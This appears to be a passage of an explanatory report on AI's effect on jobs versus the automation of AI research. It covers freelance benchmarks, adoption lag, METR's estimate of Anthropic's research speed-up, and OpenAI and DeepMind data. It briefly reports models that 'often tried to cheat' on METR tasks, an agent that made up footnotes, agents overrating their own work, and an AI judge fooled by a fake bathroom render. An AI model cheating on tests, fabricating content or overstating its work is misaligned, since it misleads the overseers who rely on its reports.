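Some of the improvement may come from better testing. Brand and Burnham note that the first models had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The models tested in July had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised drafts until it approved them. The early scores therefore seem to understate what AI could do then, which makes the trend look somewhat too steep.

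The evaluators allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. If it spent the full amount on a $200 project, the client would save only $50, before paying anyone to check the work. Since most attempts still failed, hiring the freelancer would usually have been the better choice.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge was calibrated on older models, but it then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score from the human evaluators. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge would have to open the 3D file and look around to notice the flaws, and current AI does this badly.

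This may help explain why freelance work has lagged behind coding, which a computer can score. Training with an AI judge that fails to detect a fake bathroom would teach models to produce more fake bathrooms. Human evaluators can score the work properly, but they averaged over 11 minutes per evaluation in the original study, so training with them would be slow and expensive.

The index is not a fair sample of remote work either. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, both of which would probably be hard for AI. They also excluded back-end software development, which AI is very good at, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it by looking. The remaining projects lean heavily towards pictures, video and sound. The share of remote jobs that AI can do could therefore be higher or lower than the 15.8% automation rate.

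### One researcher's attempt to automate his job

In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI tested this more directly by giving AI agents three tasks from his own work. Claude Code built a working web page for a complicated economic model, but many of its numbers were wrong. Another Claude model wrote an article from data he supplied, but after two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, he still thought it would be easier to start again. Finally, agents tried to copy a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site, which takes him about two hours. The best one copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

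At one point the agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Reliability is a bigger obstacle in a lot of ordinary work than in research, because a company can't take back a mistake its customers have seen, while an AI researcher can throw away a bad experiment.

He gave AI an even chance of building the web page properly on its first try by late 2027, copying the article by mid-2028, and writing a good article by late 2028 or early 2029. He found writing the article easier than building the web page, but expected AI to take longer to learn it, partly because good writing is hard to score. His forecast for copying may already be too cautious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, with each task taking roughly 40 minutes. The company's previous model scored 65.7%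 and took about 75 minutes per task.

He didn't expect to lose his job when AI could do all three tasks. If Claude learned to write better podcast questions than he could, for instance, he would focus on asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He thinks this can continue for a surprisingly long time, because people don't notice many of the difficult parts of a job until AI has taken over the easy ones. The same is presumably true of AI research, so someone who predicts full automation from a list of today's tasks will probably expect it too early.

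### Is AI better at research engineering than at ordinary remote work?

Research engineering is the practical side of AI research, such as writing code, fixing training runs and making models more efficient. The scores of one model, GPT-5.5, show how hard the comparison is. Most of the figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which also reports GPT-5.5's results.

| Test | Type of work | GPT-5.5's score |
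|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office tasks with clear instructions | 84.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks in 55 fields | 46.9% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work with software tools | 12.9% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 6.3% |
| Internal research debugging | AI research | 50.0% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | AI research | 38.8% |
| KernelGen | AI research | 29.3% |
| NanoGPT | AI research | 2.65% |

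One could pick rows from this table to support either answer. Test makers choose how hard their tests are, so a score of 50% on one test isn't comparable to 50% on another.

A comparison based on human working time has problems too, though it seems better at first. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol at around 11 hours, with a range from 5 to 40, and warned that the figure was not robust because the model had often tried to cheat. The Epoch AI researcher cites a finding that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If that ratio still held, 11 hours of software work would correspond to about 7 to 17 minutes of visual computer use. The ratio has probably changed, because the finding predates most of this year's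 progress in computer use.

The method doesn't fit freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken people longer. The kind of work matters more than the amount. Current models finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or try out a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly.

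AI is probably better at research engineering than at remote work that depends on seeing, hearing or using graphical software. It isn't clearly better at research engineering than at writing reports and analysing documents, at least when somebody has set out the task. The skills argument therefore fails in its simplest form. AI didn't have to master ordinary work before becoming very useful to researchers. It was already speeding up AI research substantially in 2026, although in July the best model tested still failed more than four-fifths of freelance projects.

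Replacing the researchers is harder, and Erdil and Barnett's argument holds up better on that question. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that none of the new models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Scores for ordinary work have also been rising fast. OpenAI's best result on AutomationBench rose from 18.1% to 41.4% between July and September.

Results on Agents' Last Exam have also improved. When *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) came out in June, models fully completed less than 1% of its hardest tasks on average. On the public tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which cover a broader range of difficulty, the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, fully completes 45.9%. GPT-6 Astra fully completes 42.6%, but its average score is 73.1%, which suggests that it often gets most of a task right but makes mistakes that an employer still needs someone to find.

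AI research has the same problem. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, and that adding a critic improved the work. OpenAI's researchers still often have to step in when their agents work on longer tasks. If an AI company trained its models to catch their own mistakes in research, they would probably get better at checking spreadsheets and floor plans too. The company could then sell that ability long before its models learned to choose the next experiment.

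## The case that job losses come slowly whatever the labs achieve

The arguments for research first and for jobs first both depend largely on what AI will be able to do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think employers matter more. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predicted that AI would take decades to transform the economy, because organisations change slowly however good the technology is. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they still expect AI to have large effects eventually.

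"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides the process by which AI reaches the economy into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the slower change in organisations, laws and habits needed to use it productively. Better models come from the first stage, but the adoption lag, the time between AI being able to do a task and employers widely using it for that task, builds up in the other three.

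The prediction doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. When people who expect faster change ask them what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will be pretty much like 2025.

Their attitude to automated AI research has changed somewhat. In the 2025 guide they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan took it seriously enough to put measuring it first on the agenda of a new research organisation (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they don't think automated research would remove the delays, because most of them have nothing to do with how a model is designed. AI may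 well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. Regulators could find ways to speed these up, and Kapoor and colleagues want them to try, but people would have to agree on the changes.

### Where the delay comes from

The best-known precedent is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft that drove all the machines through belts, and the owner laid out the building around the shaft. Replacing the engine with a big electric motor saved little. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work, which often meant putting up a new building.

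American factories took decades to adopt electric motors. Buteau summarises the economic historian Paul David's work on this in *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power. They took roughly forty years from the start of the electrical age to reach half. Productivity growth then accelerated by about five percentage points in the 1920s. Office computers spread faster, but they still took a couple of decades to pass 50% adoption, according to *Machine dreams*, an article on the spread of technology.

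Companies that want to use AI have to reorganise too. According to AEI, an American think tank, they must clean their data, redesign their workflows and move staff to tasks where AI helps, and some will decide that this costs too much. Those that go ahead may do worse at first. McElheran (2025) reports early losses from industrial AI in data from 2017 to 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI often speeds up work that older software had already made fast, while the slow parts of the process stay slow. For example, a law firm that drafts contracts in minutes may still wait weeks for the other side to sign.

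Liability and licensing also slow job losses. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but that included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Doctors who rely on AI for a diagnosis can still face malpractice claims, and they also have to consider professional codes and medical device regulation. A hospital that needs a doctor's signature on every report can't dismiss all its doctors, even if the software is always right.

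In practice the software is often wrong. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after it had seemed accurate in Epic's own checks. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, contrasts self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed every human at chess after three hours of playing itself. Self-driving cars took about twenty years to develop because developers had to find out on real roads what could go wrong.

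Access to data is the remaining problem. Much of what an employee knows is a trade secret or an office routine that nobody has written down, and privacy law protects a lot of the rest. If AI can learn these things only by working inside companies, each round of improvement has to wait for companies to adopt the previous one.

Better AI would shorten some of these delays more than others. A more capable model would probably make fewer mistakes and might learn an office's routines in a few days, but it couldn't grant itself a medical licence or make several organisations agree on a new system. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the problems this causes are obvious. So if AI research were automated, the delays due to reliability and data would shrink first, and those due to law and coordination would last longest.

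### How many people use AI, and how much

Estimates of AI adoption differ greatly depending on whether they count users or hours of use. In August 2024, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. But most of them used it rarely, so it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. At both ends of the range, the productivity gain is a quarter of the share of hours assisted, which implies that people produced about 25% more in an hour of work with AI than in an hour without it.

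The same study found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which only 20% of adults had adopted three years after it reached the mass market. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive, while anyone could try a chatbot for almost nothing. They think AI may have spread more slowly when measured by hours of use.

They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. OpenAI can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new ability overnight, but that doesn't mean they will use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

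These figures are from 2024 and 2025, before AI agents could do a day's work on their own, and intensive use has clearly grown since then, at least among programmers. They show that a large number of users is weak evidence of deep change, but they are too old to show how deep the change was by late 2026.

More recent evidence from Denmark suggests that job losses may also be slow because workers move to new tasks when their employers adopt AI. Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* quotes a 2026 study by the economists Humlum and Vestergaard, which found that most employers in occupations exposed to AI had already introduced chatbots. Their workers had moved to new tasks and mostly kept their jobs. The adoption lag can explain only part of this result, since these employers had already adopted AI to some extent.

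### Losing tasks without losing jobs

Labour economists separate three effects of automation. Machines displace people from some tasks. They also make the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it and employers need more people for the remaining tasks. Finally, they create new tasks, such as checking the machines' output. Employment in an occupation falls only if the first effect outweighs the other two.

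An invented example shows how much depends on demand. Suppose that 100,000 bookkeepers each prepare 100 sets of accounts a year, or 10 million in total. AI then takes over half of their tasks, which used to fill half of their time, so each bookkeeper can prepare 200 sets. The number of jobs becomes:

jobs = sets of accounts sold ÷ 200

| Sets of accounts sold per year | Bookkeepers needed | Change in employment |
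|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 75,000 | Falls by 25% |
| 20 million | 100,000 | None |
| 30 million | 150,000 | Rises by 50% |

If AI lets each accountant prepare twice as many sets of accounts, sales have to double for employment to hold. If wages are the whole cost of a set of accounts, AI is nearly free and competition makes firms pass on all the savings, the price halves. Sales then double if customers spend the same total as before. But if wages are half the cost, the price falls by only a quarter, and customers would have to spend 50% more in total for sales to double. They probably wouldn't, since a small business needs only so many sets of accounts. Spending on software might well grow that much, because people keep finding new uses for it.

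New tasks reduce the job losses. If bookkeepers spend a fifth of their time checking the AI's work, each prepares 160 sets a year, and sales of 15 million would support 93,750 jobs instead of 75,000. But if AI did 90% of the tasks and its work needed no checking, each bookkeeper could prepare 1,000 sets, and sales would have to rise tenfold to keep all the jobs. If AI did every task, higher demand would not save any jobs.

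Radiologists, who interpret medical scans, are the usual real-world example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the work within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) notes that the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products that the US regulator has cleared. Yet radiologists are in such short supply that some hospitals have backlogs of more than a month. Besides reading scans, radiologists check findings against the patient's history, decide how urgent a case is, explain the results and sign the report.

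In a talk at Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, the economist Luis Garicano tried to explain which jobs hold together like this. He distinguished jobs made up of clean, verifiable tasks from "strong bundles", whose tasks are harder to separate. Once AI can do a clean task, its price collapses, and the workers are in trouble unless demand, regulation or a preference for human service protects them. In a strong bundle, the tasks may have to be closely coordinated, or doing one may teach the worker something useful for another, as when a conversation with a patient helps a doctor interpret a scan. Sometimes the employer can judge only the combined result, and so wants one person to answer for all of it.

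Radiology is a somewhat favourable example for the slow view, because an ageing population needs more scans and the law protects doctors from competition. Narayanan also concedes, in *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, that the profession's growth doesn't seem to be due to any identified skill at which radiologists outperform AI. If so, law and habit may do more than skill to keep a radiologist's tasks together in one job. Many office jobs have no such protection. Employers could divide some of them up quickly, and job losses in those occupations could come years before mass displacement.

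Slow displacement can still hurt many people. An IMF article on earlier technological revolutions (2025) describes the economic historian Robert Allen's finding that British real wages stagnated in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution while output per worker rose. This harm might not have shown up in the unemployment rate.

### Ordinary automation first, general displacement later

The bookkeeping example depends on people remaining useful for something. Leicht thinks they will remain useful for some time and then become much less so. He expects automation to come in two phases, which people often treat as rival predictions.

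In the first phase, AI agents become better or cheaper than people at particular kinds of work, such as programming, but people still manage them and do the tasks they can't. The economy reacts much as it did to earlier machines. As software gets cheaper, customers want more of it. Work that still needs people, such as nursing, becomes relatively more expensive and better paid, and new occupations develop around AI. Some people lose their jobs, but most of them can find others.

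The second phase begins when agents are autonomous enough to leave people nothing to do in the fields where the agents work, and general enough that displaced workers can't move to another large field. In software, for example, a company of agents could deliver a finished product with no human manager. People might still find work where their disadvantage is smallest, but the pay would be poor. If an agent can do an hour's work for $2, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than that, and the cost of running agents will keep falling.

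Leicht guesses that the phases will be about five years apart. He thinks that AI companies will find it hard and expensive to train agents for work without clear measures of success, that physical work will hold agents back, and that politicians will protect some jobs that are no longer useful. He says he doesn't expect an explosion in capabilities fast enough to merge the phases. An effective software feedback loop could cause such an explosion, so his five-year estimate is much less certain if AI research is automated during the first phase.

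Leicht expects employment to look healthy during the first phase, so everyone who warned of general displacement will seem to have been wrong. Because policymakers tend to trust experts whose predictions have come true, he thinks they would be least inclined to listen to these warnings just as the second phase approached. He therefore advises people who expect mass displacement to say in advance that ordinary automation will come first. He also wants governments to collect much better data on how companies use AI, to tell when the first phase is ending.

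He still wants ordinary measures, such as wage insurance and help for displaced workers, because anger from the first phase would make it harder to agree on anything larger in the second. If he is right about the sequence, a modest backlash could come during the first phase, while people still do much of the AI research, and the demand for a new social contract could come after they have stopped doing it.

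### What could shorten the lag

Past technologies may be a poor guide to AI for several reasons, the simplest being that adoption was already speeding up before AI. *Machine dreams* cites evidence that technologies have tended to spread ever faster over the past two centuries, and the IMF article describes the productivity gains from computing as unprecedented in speed and size compared with the early gains from steam. Chicago Booth Review reports that people have taken up generative AI faster than any other technology with comparable modern data, though Narayanan and Kapoor's point about hours of use applies to that comparison. But office computers took a couple of decades to spread through companies. Even at twice that speed, AI would take about ten years, which is a long time given how fast AI has progressed recently.

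AI companies can also remove some of the delay through product design. Hardly anyone used "thinking" models at first, but they became far more popular when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to them automatically, without users having to learn anything.

A more important difference is that AI might do the work of fitting itself into a company. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around electric motors, but *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that AI will adapt itself to existing jobs, so that employers don't have to restructure the jobs around it. An agent that can program can also connect itself to a bank's old software, clean up the records and write the manual. People do much of this work now. OpenAI, for instance, has sent engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on systems that give advice about pesticides.

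In May 2026 Google announced that a team of a few dozen agents had built an operating system for $917. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined the announcement in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that shares its name with Kapoor and Narayanan's essay. They found that the "single prompt" behind the project ran to many thousands of lines, and that Google hadn't released the code for others to check. But they accepted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for a very long time without getting stuck.

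Connecting AI to a company's software could therefore soon be cheap, as long as somebody can specify what the company needs. Specifying the needs was a large part of the work in Google's experiment, and it may be harder in a company whose managers disagree about how things are done. Agents wouldn't remove the need for licences or settle who pays when something goes wrong.

New companies could avoid much of the reorganisation by never hiring the staff AI would replace. McElheran notes that established firms face higher adjustment costs than more adaptable entrants. An accountancy firm with 5,000 employees may take ten years to reorganise, but within three years it could lose its clients to a 50-person competitor that uses AI heavily. Its accountants would then lose their jobs even though the firm had hardly adopted AI. Some entrants might also ignore the rules and dare governments to stop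 them, as Uber did with taxi laws.

New companies with few staff could replace slow organisations even if those organisations never become faster, which is probably the best reason to doubt that job losses must take decades. There is some evidence against this, as McElheran finds that larger firms have led AI adoption so far, since they have more money, more data and more customers over which to spread the cost. New firms also have to win trust, and a hospital or a bank can't easily switch to a supplier with no track record. Companies with few staff are most likely to take over quickly in fields such as software, marketing and translation, where customers can judge the product and no licensed professional has to sign it off.

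### What a long lag would mean for the order

If mass displacement takes decades, AI research will probably reach parity first, even if automating it is much harder than Clark thinks. Cotra's rough guesses in April put parity around 2030. Even if it came ten years later, it would still precede job losses that build up through the 2040s. This argument holds even if research isn't especially easy for AI and AI companies don't neglect other customers.

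AI companies also face few of these delays when they automate their own research. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) said it was ironic that he and Kapoor had been advising lawyers and journalists on how to adapt, when software engineers and AI researchers had faced the question first. He said he took self-improving AI seriously, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

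It is less clear that Narayanan and his colleagues would put a date on parity. In November, Kapoor and colleagues described a growing chasm between AI's abilities on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They had asked leading agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If AI took decades to learn that kind of work, research automation and mass displacement might both come late, and the slowness of organisations would no longer determine which came first.

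A long lag is bad news for anyone who hopes that unemployment will make governments slow AI down in time. Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly relaxed about this, because they think AI does most of its good and harm when people deploy it, which gives society many chances to intervene. Their argument is more reassuring about jobs than about some other dangers, since, as they point out, an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. AI could therefore become dangerous before most people's working lives have changed much.

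The length of the lag is also hardest to predict once AI research has been automated. In a footnote to their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. Much better agents might be able to integrate themselves into existing companies, or staff new ones, as today's cannot. Mass job losses would then still follow the automation of research, but perhaps by only a few years.

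## How far AI research has been automated by late 2026

By late 2026 AI wrote most of the code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but it is much harder to say how much this sped up their research. METR has tried to find out, first by timing software developers and later by measuring how quickly one company's models were improving.

### Timing developers with and without AI

From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

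AI tools improved quickly, so METR started a second trial that August with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI cut the original group's time by 18% and the new group's by 4%. Neither result rules out a small slowdown, since both confidence intervals include a 9% increase in time.

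The second trial also missed many of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged people from joining. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger than it measured, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger (METR 2026).

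Some developers also struggled to report how long a task took, because they often worked on something else while an AI agent ran. METR considered this a less serious problem. Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only programming, which is one part of AI research.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic avoided these problems by looking at the models the company produced. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, staffing, AI use and the computing power used to train models. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not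 try those models itself.

In its 5 November report, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

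The main public evidence is a measure called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original index to solve a common problem with benchmarks. Early models fail nearly every task on a hard benchmark and later models pass nearly every one, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. The index combines many of them by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale. In its basic form it assumes that:

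expected score = σ(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and the slope determines how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting this formula to the results of many models on many benchmarks gives estimates of all the capabilities and difficulties at once. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a newer version that estimates the uncertainty better.

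The research speed-up is then the rate at which Anthropic's scores have risen since October 2025, divided by the rate before.

| METR's analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

A speed-up of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in almost two at the old pace. The 95% interval is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on assumptions about how difficulty varies among tasks. An index of this kind has no natural unit, so the same improvement on the hardest tasks can count as a few points or as many. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The problem is likely to get worse, because Anthropic's models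 already pass most of the tasks on many of its benchmarks.

METR suggests the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's own figures understated how good its earlier models were, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research. Anthropic told METR that the information could help other developers go faster. METR had also planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the study midway.

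Readers therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgement. Its record suggests that it doesn't simply accept what Anthropic tells it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and agreed that the risk was very low, but said that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. It found that a survey of Anthropic's staff was too small and badly framed, and that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

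Anthropic's public and private estimates differed, which is another reason to value an outside check. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the report's private version gave a central estimate just below two, which it described as more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

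Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company crosses when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July. In its autumn filing to sell shares, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has.

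### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors unrelated to AI were probably important in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

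A post about METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), a pseudonymous writer's page on the forum LessWrong, gives a different explanation. In 2024, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast when the company started training them to reason at length. No one credited coding agents with the speedup, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Improvement in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount, but not until late 2025. Perhaps the same kind of training caused that speedup too. Epoch AI likewise found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier ones on most of the measures it examined.

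This could easily explain how Anthropic's acceleration began, and METR accepts that a slow period beforehand may have exaggerated it. But AI could still have contributed a lot a year later. A new training method may bring quick gains at first and smaller ones afterwards, and AI's help could have kept progress fast as those gains shrank. However, METR's reasons for believing that something like this happened are redacted, so outsiders can't choose between the two explanations with much confidence.

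Anthropic's progress may also have jumped once instead of speeding up. Its Mythos models were much better than the ones before them, and someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of unreleased models make this harder to believe. Even so, a jump may explain part of the rise. When dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, the models still improved about 1.6 times as fast as before. dprkay suspects that the speed-up was about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached two times only recently.

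### Why doubling progress takes a much larger labour uplift

Cotra explains in three steps why AI must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast if it has doubled the pace of progress there.

The first concerns training compute. A model's capability depends on how much compute is used to train it and how efficiently the software uses that compute. Cotra multiplies the two, so their growth rates add. Suppose that software and compute each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one, doubling total progress from two units to four requires three units from software, three times as much as before. If software used to contribute two-thirds of progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

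The second step concerns experiments. Researchers improve software by testing ideas, which takes both their own labour and computing power. Cotra uses a simple formula from economics, in which a is the weight of labour:

software progress = labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

She assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so a, the weight on labour, is 0.5. If AI doesn't increase the compute available for experiments, labour has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up, so making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. The result is sensitive to the value of a.

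| Weight of labour | Uplift for software gains twice as fast | Uplift for software gains three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 39 |
| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, companies made up for running out of easy ideas by hiring more people and buying more chips. To sustain a faster pace without buying chips any faster, they need a labour uplift that keeps growing. Cotra guesses that after several months of accelerated progress, Anthropic needs an uplift of about 10.

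That would be far more valuable than ten times as many researchers, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten days to work for each day that passes in the outside world. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same through hiring, no matter how many people it hired.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure. In informal emoji polls on Slack, the company's chat system, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The match with Cotra's 10 is weak evidence, because her method gives a range wide enough to fit almost any answer from the staff. Her calculation starts from a speed-up of 2, but METR also considered 1.3 and 3 plausible. If software and training compute contribute equally, a speed-up of 1.3 requires a labour uplift of only about 2.6, while a speed-up of 3 requires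 25, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

The polls are also weak evidence, and METR treats them that way. Its trials had shown that developers often misjudge how much AI helps them. Respondents may also have considered only their coding, while Cotra's figure covers all their work, including meetings and thinking. Anthropic warned in June that its eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. If so, the true uplift was well below eight in the spring and would have had to rise rapidly to reach 10 by October.

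Other close observers had expected much less. Anthropic had earlier reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having all staff work four times faster at everything. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with her modelling, had expected research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's finding doesn't show that the fourfold figure was right at the time, but it makes a large labour uplift by October quite plausible.

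### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI than about how much faster its models improve. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every day of human work, counting eight hours of running time as one workday. Before June, the agents ran for less time in total than people worked. The ratio measures how long agents ran, not how much of the research they did, since an agent can spend eight hours on something that turns out to be useless.

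At OpenAI, the average number of experiments per researcher who runs them reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than the year before. The decline of office hours is perhaps better evidence of automation. Several teams held them for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell in 2026 because agents had become good at fixing such problems, and one team ended its office hours.

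In November, OpenAI reported that its staff had given agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that the agents finished 46% of them (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). That success rate can save researchers a lot of time if they can quickly tell which attempts worked. But an agent that fails at more than half of such tasks can't run a months-long research project without someone to notice the failures.

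OpenAI says that people still set its priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide what to scale up. It believes that agents are "meaningfully accelerating" its research, but its September report gives no figure for the overall speed-up. The company may want to impress investors, but its chief scientist has warned of the risks of automated research and hoped for a slowdown, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026).

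### Why Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up

In October 2026, a few weeks before METR published its findings, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

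The 88% figure is a poor measure of speed. If a programmer used to spend a day on a change and now spends ten minutes directing an agent, the change still needs a human. METR's account of Anthropic also mostly describes AI helping people, so the two companies may not differ much on this point.

The steady index is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's acceleration, but Cotra's arithmetic can explain part of the difference. If AI made DeepMind's researchers twice as fast at everything, software progress would be about 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, assuming again that software and training compute contribute equally. A company could easily miss a change of that size in a noisy index. A tenfold labour uplift would be much harder to miss, so DeepMind's researchers were probably getting less from AI than Cotra estimates for Anthropic.

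Several things could explain this difference. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos since before its limited release in April, and DeepMind may have had nothing as good at research engineering. DeepMind is also part of a much larger company, which may take longer to change how it works. The real difference may be smaller than it appears, because part of Anthropic's speed-up came from recovering after a slow period. The companies' indexes may also measure different things, and METR's own range for Anthropic goes down to 1.1.

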